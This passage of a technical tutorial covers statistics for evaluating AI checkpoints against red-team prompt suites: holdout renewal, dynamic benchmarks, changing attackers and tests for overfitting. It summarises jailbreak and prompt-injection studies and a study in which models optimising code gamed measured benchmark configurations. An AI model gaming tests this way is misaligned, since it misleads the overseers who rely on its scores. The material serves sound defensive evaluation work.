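The guarantee also covers only checkpoints that the developer fixed in advance. Suppose a checkpoint fails on 20% of both halves, and the developer trains it until it refuses every open prompt but is no better on the hidden ones. The hidden prompts still give an estimate of 20%, but the failure rate on the pool is now 10%. That error is larger than the margin, because the training depended on the random split. Here the estimate errs on the safe side by overstating the failure rate, but training in response to hidden scores can make the estimate too low. The developer could in principle name a class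 that includes every checkpoint the training might produce, but for a large neural network the VC dimension, and therefore also the Littlestone dimension, is far too large for a pool of this size.

For the listed checkpoints, the developer could run the whole pool and learn the exact rates. The coin flip is valuable because it makes the hidden set comparable with the open one, which later development will use up. Other splits can fail badly. If the developer hides the newest prompts, for example, most of the hidden set will be attacks on the newest checkpoint, so that checkpoint will look worse than the others for that reason alone.

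Prompts from the same template should share a coin flip, and the formula then uses the number of templates instead of the number of prompts. With 100 templates of 20 prompts each, the margin is 39 points.

### Dynamic benchmarks

When developers also train on the new prompts, they need to know whether repeated rounds of attack and training keep improving the model. Researchers call a data set that grows this way a dynamic benchmark. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) gives the first theory of how it behaves.

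Their model covers classifiers and is deliberately optimistic. It starts with a data distribution $D_0$, and in each round developers train a classifier whose error on the current distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Annotators then find all of its errors on the target distribution $D$, and the next distribution mixes $D_0$ and the errors from every round so far in equal parts. The model also assumes that some classifier makes no errors, the labels are always right, and data are unlimited. The final product is a majority vote of the classifiers from all the rounds.

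After three rounds, the error of the majority vote is at most of order $\varepsilon^2$ if $D_0$ is close to $D$. The constant is easy to calculate when $D_0 = D$.

- The first classifier is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of $D$. Those errors make up half of the second distribution, so the second classifier repeats at most a share $2\varepsilon$ of them. The two are both wrong on at most $2\varepsilon^2$ of $D$.
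- The third distribution has three equal parts, so the third classifier repeats at most a share $3\varepsilon$ of each earlier classifier's errors. It shares at most $3\varepsilon^2$ with the first. The second classifier's own error on $D$ can be as high as $2\varepsilon$, so the third shares at most $6\varepsilon^2$ with it.

The majority vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error is at most $11\varepsilon^2$. If each round has an error of 1%, the vote has an error of at most 0.11%.

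Adding more rounds does not always reduce the error. For any number of rounds and any choice of weights, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the error of the vote is at least $\varepsilon^2/8$. This happens because each earlier set of errors makes up a smaller part of the benchmark as it grows. With 100 equal parts, a classifier can get one part entirely wrong and still have an error of only 1%.

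Incorrect labels make the problem worse. If a share of the distribution larger than $\varepsilon$ has random labels, no classifier can get those examples right, so annotators keep finding them until they make up a substantial part of the benchmark. The same could happen to an adversarial suite if it contains many borderline prompts on which judges disagree.

Shirali and colleagues also analyse a two-level design that runs a three-round benchmark three times, with each run starting from the errors of the previous ones. This design reduces the error to order $\varepsilon^3$ but requires nine rounds of annotation, and in the worst case its error, too, stops falling at $\varepsilon^3/2$.

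They simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and SNLI, a language-inference data set, to see whether the limit matters outside constructed cases. They kept only examples that a base model classified correctly, so that zero error was possible, and gave more weight to the errors of each new classifier. In 100 runs on the images and 50 on the text, the average error of the majority vote levelled off above zero. The simulations support the theory, but they used small models and a reweighting rule in place of human annotators, so they don't show how human red-teamers would do.

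None of this bounds the failure rate of the checkpoint a developer would release, which is normally a single model rather than a vote. The closest result applies when training reaches zero error on each distribution. At most $1/\alpha$ classifiers can then have an error above $\alpha$ on the target distribution. With $\alpha$ set to 5%, at most 20 classifiers can exceed that error, however many rounds there are, but the latest classifier can be one of them.

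#### Twenty rounds of data collection

Experiments with people were rare when the theory appeared, and most covered only one to three rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a short passage, and the experiment used ten passages. In every round, three groups of crowdworkers each wrote 550 sentences for a separate data set. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model retrained after every round.

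Experts wrote 1,000 test sentences without using a model, and 979 remained after quality checks. Over the first four rounds, the data from the group without a model gave the highest accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data was the most accurate, making 26% fewer errors than the model trained on the first group's data.

The result does not contradict the theory, which limits what the process can guarantee in the worst case. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because performance was beginning to level off. They also used a small language model from 2019 and only ten passages, so the number of useful rounds could be quite different for a current model. A safety team can still copy the test set, because the experts' sentences allowed a comparison that did not depend on who had attacked which model. The rate at which workers fooled the retrained model fell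 during the study, but it depended on the workers' skill as well as on the model.

### Letting the model abstain

All of these methods estimate how often a model fails. Another approach is to let the model decline inputs on which it might fail. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for classifiers that can do this, such as a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless before they reach a language model. The guarantee holds whatever test examples the adversary chooses.

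A classifier that has to answer every time can't have such a guarantee, because an adversary who finds one example it gets wrong can submit that example a thousand times. Allowing it to abstain is not enough, since it also has to detect when something is wrong. Rejectron, the algorithm from Goldwasser and colleagues, therefore receives the whole batch of unlabelled test examples before it decides which ones to answer.

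1. Train a classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples from an ordinary distribution $P$.
2. The adversary, who knows $h$, the training data and the algorithm, submits $n$ test examples.
3. Search for another classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test examples.
4. If there is one, reject every example on which the two disagree, and search again among the rest. Stop when no such classifier remains.

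The method works because the correct labelling is, by assumption, a classifier of this type, and it agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ were wrong on many of the accepted test examples, the search would find the correct labelling, or a similar classifier, and continue. The method rejects few ordinary examples because the regions it rejects contain almost no training data.

The share of test examples the classifier gets wrong, plus the share of ordinary examples from $P$ it rejects, is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can do much better. Bringing the total down to 5% requires about 400 training examples per unit of VC dimension, before constants and logarithms, which is feasible for a simple filter but not for a large neural network. If even the best classifier of its type has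 an error rate of 1%, the total can't in general be guaranteed to fall much below 10%.

The classifier can reject any number of the adversary's examples, and it should be able to, because rejecting all of them may be the right response. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower- and upper-case ones. A simpler variant of the method rejected mostly capitals.

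For a language model, abstaining would mean refusing a prompt or passing it to a person. An attacker could then no longer cause many harmful answers, but could still cause many refusals and a lot of work for the reviewers. A developer who compares checkpoints with such a filter also needs to measure how many ordinary requests the filter rejects, because a filter that rejects everything has a failure rate of zero.

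## Replacing the hidden prompts with fresh ones

Limiting feedback makes a hidden suite last longer, but the developer learns little from each test. With holdout renewal, the developer instead uses each hidden set once, studies all the results, and draws a new set for the next checkpoint. Each round has five steps.

1. Freeze the candidate checkpoint, together with its system prompt and the settings for generating text.
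2. Draw $n$ new items independently from the distribution $D$. If a stateless attack procedure writes the prompts, the items are seeds.
3. Test the checkpoint on these items and calculate its failure rate.
4. Release everything to the developer, including the individual responses.
5. Move the used items to the development set.

### Why the ordinary bound applies again

Let $\mathcal{H}_t$ be the complete record of the project at the moment when the developer freezes checkpoint $c_t$. It contains all earlier prompts, responses and scores, along with $c_t$ itself. The new items are independent of this record. Given the record, $c_t$ is therefore a fixed checkpoint facing an i.i.d. sample, and Hoeffding's inequality applies:

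$$P\big(|\hat{R}_t(c_t) - R(c_t)| \ge \varepsilon \mid \mathcal{H}_t\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the failure rate on the items of round $t$. The right-hand side is the same for every possible past, so the bound also holds without the condition. By the union bound, the probability of an error of $\varepsilon$ or more in any of $T$ rounds is at most $2Te^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. There is no need to count possible transcripts, however much the developer has learned from earlier rounds.

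For 20 rounds, a margin of 5 points and a total error probability of 5%, each round needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(2 \cdot 20/0.05)}{2 \cdot 0.05^2} \approx 1{,}337$$

items, or 26,740 in all. By transcript counting, a single reused set would need about 3,500 items if the developer saw only pass-or-fail results, and about 41,100 if the developer saw exact scores. Renewal is therefore expensive compared with one-bit feedback but cheaper than reusing a set with exact scores.

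A developer who doesn't know the number of rounds in advance can give each round a smaller share of the error probability than the one before, as in REUSE. If round $t$ gets a share of $6/(\pi^2t^2)$, the first round needs 838 items and the twentieth needs 2,036, for a total of about 33,700 over the twenty rounds.

### What "fresh" requires

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proves a version of this result for AI agents that modify themselves. The proof requires the candidate to be frozen before the test items are drawn, and the measures and thresholds to be chosen before anyone sees the results. The items must be drawn independently from a declared distribution and must not have been used to build or tune the candidate.

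Drawing items after the freeze is the easiest rule to check, but the developer could also collect all 26,740 items at the start and open 1,337 at a time, as long as no information about the unopened items reaches training.

Each round needs new templates, because new wording alone does not make an item fresh. Suppose the developer sees the letter from a worried parent in round 3 and trains a checkpoint to recognise it. If round 4 uses the same letter with new requests, its items are not independent of the checkpoint. Here $n$ is the number of templates.

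If only some of the prompts are replaced, the proof covers only the fresh ones. For example, if a set of 1,000 prompts keeps 800 old ones and gains 200 fresh ones, the margin for a single test is 9.6 points, based on the 200 alone.

An item also stops being fresh when its result affects the next decision. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) uses the term "lockbox" for a test set reserved for the final result, and requires a new one once test feedback has influenced the model.

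An inconclusive result similarly tempts evaluators to add more items. Lonkar allows this only under a sampling plan fixed beforehand or with a method that stays valid under continuous monitoring, such as an e-process.

### Reuse, split or buy

Suppose a developer plans ten rounds. In each round, one candidate must beat the current checkpoint, and the two disagree on 10% of prompts. With 1,000 reused prompts and decision-only feedback, Sun and colleagues' REUSE can detect a gain of about 5.4 points in round 10 if two candidates have already been promoted.

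The developer could instead split the 1,000 prompts into ten sets, or buy 1,000 new ones for every round. Dividing the 5% equally gives each round an error probability of 0.5%. The approximation used for REUSE then gives

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot 0.1 \cdot \ln(2/0.005)}{n}}.$$

| Plan | Total prompts | Detectable gain in round 10 | What the developer may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse one set of 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.4 points | Promotion decisions |
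| Split it into ten sets of 100 | 1,000 | 10.9 points | Everything, after each round |
| Buy 1,000 new prompts each round | 10,000 | 3.5 points | Everything, after each round |

The figure for the split plan is higher than any possible gain, because a candidate that disagrees with the incumbent on 10% of prompts can be at most 10 points better. The formula is rough for such small sets, but even by an exact calculation, a candidate that wins every disagreement passes only about 68% of the time if half of each round's error probability goes to the sign test, as in REUSE.

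Using new prompts gives the most sensitive test in the table, but it takes ten times as many prompts. If the developer had all 10,000 at the start and reused them with decision-only feedback, the detectable gain in round 10 would be about 1.7 points. Reuse is therefore more sensitive for the same number of prompts, and the advantage of replacing prompts is that the developer can study the results. Replacement also suits a developer who receives new prompts gradually and cannot collect 10,000 before the first test.

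The number of rounds matters too. With only two rounds, splitting 1,000 prompts lets the developer detect a gain as small as 4.2 points in the second round, compared with 3.8 points for reuse after one promotion. The loss of sensitivity is small, and the developer can see every response.

Reuse works best when promotions are rare. The 5.4 points would fall to 4.3 with no earlier promotions and rise to 5.8 with five. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a similar count of possible histories for a coding agent that accumulates skills.

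Two other circumstances favour replacing the hidden prompts, regardless of the numbers. If individual results have leaked from the hidden set, the guarantee for decision-only feedback no longer holds. If attackers have changed methods, a reused set still correctly estimates the failure rate against the old methods, but the developer may no longer care about that rate.

### When to renew

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system for managing test sets. Continuous integration means testing every software change automatically. One team writes a condition, such as "the new model is at least 2 points more accurate than the old one", and supplies the number of test items the system calculates it needs. A separate team of developers submits models, and the system tests each one and returns pass or fail. When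 the test set is used up, the system signals that a new one is needed, and the developers can then use the old set for their own work.

The number of fresh prompts needed depends on what the developers learn and when they replace the prompts. The table shows Renggli and colleagues' figures for 32 models that must meet a minimum accuracy, with a margin of 5 points and an error probability of 0.01%.

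| Feedback to developers | Renewal | Items |
|---|---|---|
| None while the set is in use | After 32 tests | 2,536 |
| Pass or fail | After 32 tests | 6,279 |
| Pass or fail | At the first pass, or after 32 tests | 2,536 per set |
| Pass or fail | After every test | 81,152 |

If the hidden set is replaced as soon as a model passes, each set needs no more items than it would if developers got no feedback. While a set is in use, every earlier answer from it was "fail", so there is only one possible transcript and the developers' next 32 models are in effect a fixed list. For 32 tests, this uses fewer items in total than the second row if at most one model passes. A third set would bring the total to 7,608, which is more than the second row.

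**A schedule** is the simplest trigger because it does not depend on results. Renggli and colleagues considered 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Judging a long response to an adversarial prompt takes longer. At one minute per response, even the 1,337 items for one round of the earlier example would take about 22 hours.

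Comparing two models takes fewer labels, because items they answer identically do not affect the difference between them. If the models disagree on 10% of items, Renggli and colleagues need 2,188 labels per model for a tolerance of one point. They also tested the method on eight models from a past contest in recognising emotions in text, which had 5,509 test items. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 items for a tolerance of two points, but the existing items were enough because the models rarely disagreed. This reduction is harder to achieve for language models because two responses rarely match word for word. A developer would need a reliable way to identify prompts on which the verdicts must agree, such as those that both checkpoints plainly refuse.

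**A spent budget** is the trigger for replacement that follows most directly from the theory. With one-bit feedback, the developer replaces the set after reaching the permitted number of tests or improvements. The new set has an empty transcript, but the probability of error still accumulates over the whole project. If a developer tests the same unsafe checkpoint on five fresh sets, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 23%. Lonkar therefore numbers all tests in one sequence and never restarts it, even after a rejection or a return to an older version.

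**An alarm** prompts renewal when there is evidence that the old set has become misleading. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) describes a follow-up to ease.ml/ci that provides such alarms with probabilistic guarantees. It reports better results than resampling methods, with test sets about a tenth of the size. However, an alarm based on the hidden items reveals something about them even when it doesn't go off, so its output has to count as part of the transcript. It is reasonable to renew early after an alarm, but the budget still applies without one.

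### Fresh audits of self-generated updates

An AI agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools or memory can propose a long series of updates, each based on all earlier results. Lonkar's evidence-governed adoption audits every frozen proposal on fresh items. The proposal must beat the current version by a chosen margin on at least one main objective. It may fall only a limited amount below a fixed reference version on any protected capability. It must also satisfy absolute rules, such as limits on which tools it may use, and pass a limited trial before it becomes permanent.

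The audit also corrects for an automated judge that favours the new version. On a second fresh sample, it compares the judge with a more trusted procedure, such as human review. Let $\bar{d}$ be the average improvement according to the judge on $n$ items, and $\bar{w}$ the average amount by which the judge overstates the improvement on $m$ other items. If each estimate has error probability $e$, the lower limit on the true improvement is

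$$L = \bar{d} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}} - \bar{w} - \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/e)}{m}}.$$

The last term is large because the judge can be wrong about both versions, so the overstatement ranges from −2 to 2.

In Lonkar's simulation, harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the judge overstated every update by 0.25, so they appeared to gain 0.15, well above the required 0.05. The correction reduced the number of simulated campaigns that accepted at least one harmful update from 2,997 of 3,000 to zero. But when the second sample came from the wrong distribution and therefore showed an overstatement of only 0.05, all 3,000 campaigns accepted a harmful update despite the correction. The simulation tested the statistics under chosen conditions, without a real agent.

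The method needs very large samples. With three tests per update and 1,000 items in each sample, the two margins in the formula already add up to 31 points at the first audit. According to Lonkar's formula, reliably detecting a gain 10 points above the threshold requires 84,564 items per test at the first audit and 158,247 at the tenth. A developer with an ordinary suite can follow the order of the steps and check the judge separately, but cannot obtain the full guarantee.

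### New prompts that favour the challenger

Fresh prompts drawn from a fixed distribution favour neither checkpoint. But red-teamers often create new prompts by attacking the model they already have, the incumbent. Testing on the incumbent's failures gives any challenger an unfair advantage, as in the earlier example of checkpoints A and B. Dynamic benchmarks have the same problem.

Suppose the incumbent checkpoint fails on 10% of an attacker's draft prompts, the challenger fails on 12%, and both fail on the same 5%. Each checkpoint always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The challenger is slightly less safe, but the scores depend heavily on which drafts go into the new set.

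| Prompts in the new set | Incumbent's failure rate | Challenger's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random drafts | 10% | 12% |
| Drafts that defeat the incumbent | 100% | 50% |
| Drafts that defeat at least one checkpoint | 59% | 71% |
| Equal numbers that defeat each checkpoint | 71% | 75% |
| Half random, half that defeat the incumbent | 55% | 31% |

The size of the advantage depends on how closely the checkpoints are related. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* filtered test sets with 18 different models. Models that shared a pretrained base with the filtering model did much worse on the filtered set. A challenger trained from the incumbent may therefore share some of its handicap, while one from a separate training run probably shares less. Even among models with a different base from the filtering model, rankings changed with the choice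 of filtering model, so an unrelated filtering model does not guarantee a fair ranking.

#### Rerunning one frozen attack on both

The most direct remedy is to rerun the same stateless procedure on both checkpoints, with the same fresh seeds and budget, and make a paired comparison of the resulting rates.

Fresh prompts don't remove every advantage the challenger has. If engineers spent months tuning the procedure against the incumbent, the procedure may contain mostly tricks that work on the incumbent. The bound is still valid for that procedure, but the challenger faces a weaker attack. The developer should tune the procedure on both checkpoints, or on other models, before freezing it and drawing the seeds.

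#### Mining against both

If the developer runs every draft on both checkpoints and keeps those that defeat at least one, the order of the scores is correct, because both failure rates are divided by the same 17%, the share of drafts kept. The division also enlarges the difference from 2 points to about 12, so the developer has to record the number of discarded drafts to recover the original rates.

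Collecting equal numbers of successful attacks on each checkpoint is less informative. In the example, the gap is then only 4 points. If the checkpoints had no failures in common, both would score 50%, even if one failed ten times as often as the other. Attackers should therefore spend equal effort on each checkpoint and report how often they succeeded.

#### Mixing independent sources

Using prompts from several sources makes it less likely that one attacker's blind spots will determine the result of the comparison. But mixing sources only reduces a bias and doesn't remove it. In the example, the checkpoints are already ranked in the wrong order when slightly more than 4% of the prompts come from the incumbent's failures and the rest are random drafts.

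Independent sources can also be hard to find. Jailbreaks from last month's user traffic are not neutral if the incumbent was the deployed model, because users will have repeated and shared the ones that worked on it. Better sources are people who have used neither checkpoint and attacks developed on unrelated models. The developer should fix each source's weight before testing and report the results for each source separately.

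Rerunning a frozen attack is the best of the three for deciding whether to promote a checkpoint, because it has a clear target and a valid bound. Mining against both is better for finding weaknesses, and the mixture can show whether the result depends on one kind of attack.

### Changing the attacker

A frozen attack procedure eventually becomes outdated, but scores from its replacement cannot be compared directly with earlier ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and, some months later, its successor, Fable 5.1. The second round kept the same harmful goals and final judges but used a newer model to carry out the attacks. The attack success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Franco points out that the difference cannot be attributed to the target alone, because both the attacker and the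 target changed.

An overlap set makes it possible to separate the two effects. It consists of fresh seeds on which the developer runs both the old and the new attacker. Write $A$ for the old procedure, $A'$ for the new one, $c$ for the incumbent and $c'$ for the challenger. Then

$$R_{A'}(c') - R_A(c) = \big[R_{A'}(c') - R_{A'}(c)\big] + \big[R_{A'}(c) - R_A(c)\big].$$

The first bracket is the difference between the checkpoints under the new attacker, and the second is the effect of the new attacker on the incumbent. Suppose the overlap set gives these failure rates:

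| Checkpoint | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 4% | 16% |
| Challenger | 3% | 12% |

Under the new attacker, the challenger is 4 points better than the incumbent. The change of attacker adds 12 points to the incumbent's rate, so a developer who compared the incumbent's old score with the challenger's new one would wrongly conclude that the challenger was 8 points worse. With 1,000 seeds and the two checkpoints disagreeing on 10% of them, the 95% interval for the 4-point difference extends about 2 points on either side.

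The developer needs only the right-hand column to choose between these two checkpoints. The left-hand column helps with older checkpoints that nobody will test again. The challenger's score rose by 9 points rather than 12, so the developer can't assume that adding 12 points to an old score accounts for the new attacker. Multiplying the old scores by four fits both rows, but two checkpoints are weak evidence for a general rule. If an old checkpoint might still be released, the developer should rerun it under the new attacker.

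Prompts from earlier rounds are a poor overlap set because the challenger may have trained on them. The old checkpoint cannot have trained on new seeds, so a fair comparison requires keeping old checkpoints and a working copy of the old attacker, including any model that scores its drafts.

Lonkar gives a guarantee for a related case, where the reference checkpoint changes but the test distribution does not. Each new reference has to pass a "bridge test" against the previous one on fresh items, and the permitted losses add up. After three replacements that each allow a loss of 2 points, a candidate allowed to be 3 points worse than the latest reference could be 9 points worse than the original. A new attacker changes the prompt distribution, so the developer cannot simply add these losses across the change. The developer has to test the last reference under the new attacker and start a new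 series from that result.

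## Checking a selected checkpoint for overfitting to the suite

A test on fresh prompts gives a valid bound on a checkpoint's failure rate, regardless of how the old suite was used. It does not show whether the checkpoint scored well on the old suite because it is safer in general or because it became good at passing those particular prompts.

Each check below compares two failure rates, which can differ for more than one reason. It therefore helps to run every test on a control checkpoint too, one that the developer saved before anyone drew the suite. In this invented example, red-teamers wrote the prompts against other models, so nobody selected prompts for defeating either checkpoint. Each figure comes from 1,000 tests.

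| Test | Control | Selected checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reused prompts | 20% | 2% |
| Unopened prompts from the original draw | 20% | 5% |
| Prompts collected later | 24% | 7% |
| Withheld attack family | 25% | 18% |
| Attack rerun on each checkpoint | 40% | 30% |
| Reused prompts, reworded | 20% | 4% |

### Reused and fresh prompts

The developer first reruns the reused prompts to sample new responses, because a checkpoint can be selected partly through lucky responses. The figures in the first row come from such a rerun.

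The best fresh prompts for this check are ones the developer set aside at random when creating the suite and never opened. They have the same distribution as the reused prompts, so only overfitting or chance can explain a difference. Here the selected checkpoint's failure rate rises from 2% on the reused prompts to 5% on the fresh ones. An approximate 95% interval for the increase runs from 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

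A developer without such a reserve has to collect new prompts, which may be harder or easier than the old ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) separates the possible causes. Let $S$ be the reused set, $S'$ the new one, and $D$ and $D'$ their distributions. In terms of failure rates,

$$\hat{R}_{S'}(c) - \hat{R}_S(c) = \underbrace{R_D(c) - \hat{R}_S(c)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{R_{D'}(c) - R_D(c)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{\hat{R}_{S'}(c) - R_{D'}(c)}_{\text{generalisation gap}}.$$

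The adaptivity gap consists of the overfitting plus some chance error from the old sample. The generalisation gap comes only from chance, because the new prompts are independent of the checkpoint, and it shrinks as the new set grows. Collecting more prompts does not shrink the distribution gap. The developer observes only the sum of the three gaps.

In the example, the selected checkpoint fails on 7% of the prompts collected later, 5 points more than on the reused ones. The control's failure rate also rises, by 4 points, so the new prompts are harder. Subtracting those 4 points leaves 1 point of overfitting. But the control's rate rose by a fifth, and it is equally reasonable to apply the same proportional increase to the selected checkpoint. That would raise its rate only from 2% to 2.4%, leaving 4.6 points of overfitting. The estimate from the unopened prompts is about 3 points. A control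 can show that the distribution has changed, but not how much the change affects another checkpoint.

Two studies from 2019 made this kind of comparison on ordinary benchmarks. One, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Competitors could repeatedly test their models on a holdout set that determined a public ranking, while a separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

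In the ImageNet study, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for two image benchmarks by following the original procedures. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, so chance could explain a drop in accuracy of about 1 percentage point at most, but the actual drop was much larger. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary, however, improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones. Improvements produced by overfitting should have mostly disappeared, so a change of distribution is the likelier main cause of the drop.

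A reused benchmark could still identify the better models, even though their scores were too high for the new images. A reused test suite may likewise rank checkpoints correctly but understate their failure rates, so a developer who needs a failure rate below 5% can't rely on the ranking alone.

### Known and withheld attack families

Unopened prompts from the original draw contain the same kinds of attack as the suite. To find out whether the improvement extends to other kinds, the developer withholds a whole attack family from training and selection, then tests the final checkpoint on it. Grouped folds serve a similar purpose, but they test models trained for each fold rather than the checkpoint the developer intends to release.

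In the example, training reduced failures on unopened prompts from known families from 20% to 5%, but on the withheld family only from 25% to 18%. The model learned mainly to resist the attack families it was trained on. It did not just overfit to individual items, since the improvement carried over to new prompts from those families. More prompts from the known families would not help with other families, but training on more families might.

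Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report a large test of this kind in *GPT-Red*. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to find prompt injections and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The researchers ranked some of the attacks by how often they succeeded against a defending model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and withheld the stronger half. They also withheld one data set from each broad domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with elevated access to tools.

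GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in every withheld group, and 89% in the best case, so training clearly helped against attacks it had not used. But the remaining failures do not measure overfitting. The researchers chose one group of withheld attacks for its strength, so even a model that had learned nothing specific to the training attacks would be expected to score lower on it. Ambiguous cases and grading errors also prevented any model from reaching 100% on some tests. Withholding attack families at random would avoid the first problem.

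### Replayed and regenerated attacks

A checkpoint can block every saved prompt and still be vulnerable to the procedure that generated them. In the third check, the developer reruns the attack procedure on the final checkpoint with fresh seeds. If the procedure is stateless, the result also gives a valid bound on the rerun rate.

A rerun usually finds more failures than a replay even without overfitting, because prompts written against one model often work less well on another. The control in the example fails on 20% of the replayed prompts and 40% of those regenerated in the rerun, despite never training on any of them. Comparing how much training reduced each failure rate is therefore more informative. Training reduced the rate by nine tenths on the replay but only a quarter on the rerun, so most of the improvement on saved prompts disappears when the attacker can respond to the new checkpoint.

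Two studies from 2026 report results for both kinds of test. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CART, tested a single target model, Kimi K2.6, with seven models taking turns writing the attacks and judging the answers. When the researchers replayed stored prompts, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on the judge. When they regenerated the attacks, it ranged from 8.1% to 77% across the 49 combinations of attacker and judge.

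The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation among those combinations, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The average failure rate was 57.8% with GPT-5.5 as the attacker and 12.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A failure rate from a rerun is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports which attacker produced it.

In CART's tests of tool-using agents, replayed attacks caused almost no failures, but regenerated ones caused a substantial number in all seven target models. The models also ranked differently than on text-only tests. On tests of instruction following, however, regenerated attacks were less effective than replay against Kimi, whose average risk score was 0.17 out of 5 with CART and 0.52 with replay.

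None of these gaps measures overfitting directly. CART concentrates on weak spots and also tests for problems, such as hallucination, that the stored prompts may not cover. Still, the results show that a replay rate near zero is weak evidence that an adaptive attacker will fail.

The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them; one apparent success was a grading error. Given access to GPT-5.6, GPT-Red then wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, and fewer than 4% succeeded. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so testing it against an attacker that played no part in its training would provide stronger evidence.

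The same paper confirms that replay can miss weaknesses specific to one model. In an early run against nine defending models, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight. The developer should therefore include at least one attack procedure from outside the training process in the final check of a checkpoint, and run the same procedure on the control.

### Behaviour tied to recognisable test items

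A checkpoint may have learned to recognise features of the test items that are unrelated to safety, such as a name or a phrase. To check for this, the developer has someone rewrite every reused prompt, changing names, numbers and wording but keeping the request and the type of attack.

The control in the example fails on 20% of both versions, so rewriting did not make the prompts harder overall. The selected checkpoint's failure rate rises from 2% on the original prompts to 4% on the reworded ones. Suppose 15 prompts cause a failure in both versions, 25 only when reworded and 5 only in the original wording. If the wording made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about 0.03% of the time. About 2 of the 3 points of overfitting therefore seem to depend on wording. The remaining point may depend on something the rewriting left unchanged, such as the subject of the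 request.

Optimisation can produce this kind of dependence without anyone intending it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) calls this benchmark fingerprinting and studies it in 22 programming tasks, ten scientific and twelve cryptographic. In each task, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 tried to speed up a small program that runs on a graphics processor, with no instruction to exploit the benchmark. The model proposed a new version in each of 10 to 15 rounds, and the system kept each version that ran faster on three measured configurations, such as particular problem sizes. After the search, Gallego tested the final program once on a held-out configuration.

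Of 65 searches, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster on the measured configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the improvement did not carry over. Gallego examined the code to find out why.

| Reason the improvement did not carry over | Programs | Speed in one example, relative to the original program |
|---|---|---|
| The program favoured the measured configurations and neglected others | 9 | 8.14 times on measured configurations, 0.90 on the held-out one |
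| Code that the search never ran gave wrong results | 2 | 36.5 times on measured configurations, wrong results on the held-out one |
| The method suited the measured data or sizes | 3 | 6.87 times on measured configurations, 1.02 on the held-out one |
| The held-out configuration left no room for improvement | 2 | 1.40 times on measured configurations, 1.01 on the held-out one |

The last two programs had not overfitted, which leaves 14 of 53, or 26%. A developer should therefore look for the cause of each failure as well as report the rate.

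Some programs explicitly checked for a measured configuration, which a text search of the code could find. Another program had no such check, but it ran 2.1 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations and a third as fast as the original on the held-out one. A language model's weights contain no readable branches to search, so a developer has to look for overfitting by changing the test items.

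A held-out item also has to stay secret. Three of the cryptographic task descriptions disclosed the held-out configuration by mistake, and four winning programs included code written specifically for that configuration. Gallego counted these as successes, so the 30% may be too low. When he repeated the tasks without the disclosure, the special code disappeared. The number of programs that passed the held-out test barely changed, from seven to eight of nine, but one fell from 2.31 times the original's speed to 0.68 times.

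The experiment used one type of chip and ran each search once. An AI model assigned the reasons for failure, and a second AI grader agreed in 15 of 21 cases. Three measured configurations are also much easier to single out than 1,000 prompts.

Gallego proves a bound for programs that give special treatment to at most $L$ particular configurations. If no configuration has a probability above $\mu$, and special treatment changes a score by at most $\sigma$, the expected overstatement on $N$ random test items is at most

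$$2\sigma L\sqrt{\mu/N}.$$

With $L = 128$, $N = 2{,}048$ and $\mu = 0.00001$, this is 1.8% of $\sigma$. The argument assumes that the special cases are guesses, fixed without seeing the test items, so it does not apply once a checkpoint has trained on the suite. It also does not cover programs that recognise whole groups of items. Such a program could exploit a suite of 1,000 prompts built from 50 templates, so the rewriting test should change the templates too.

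### Rebuilding a checkpoint from a short description

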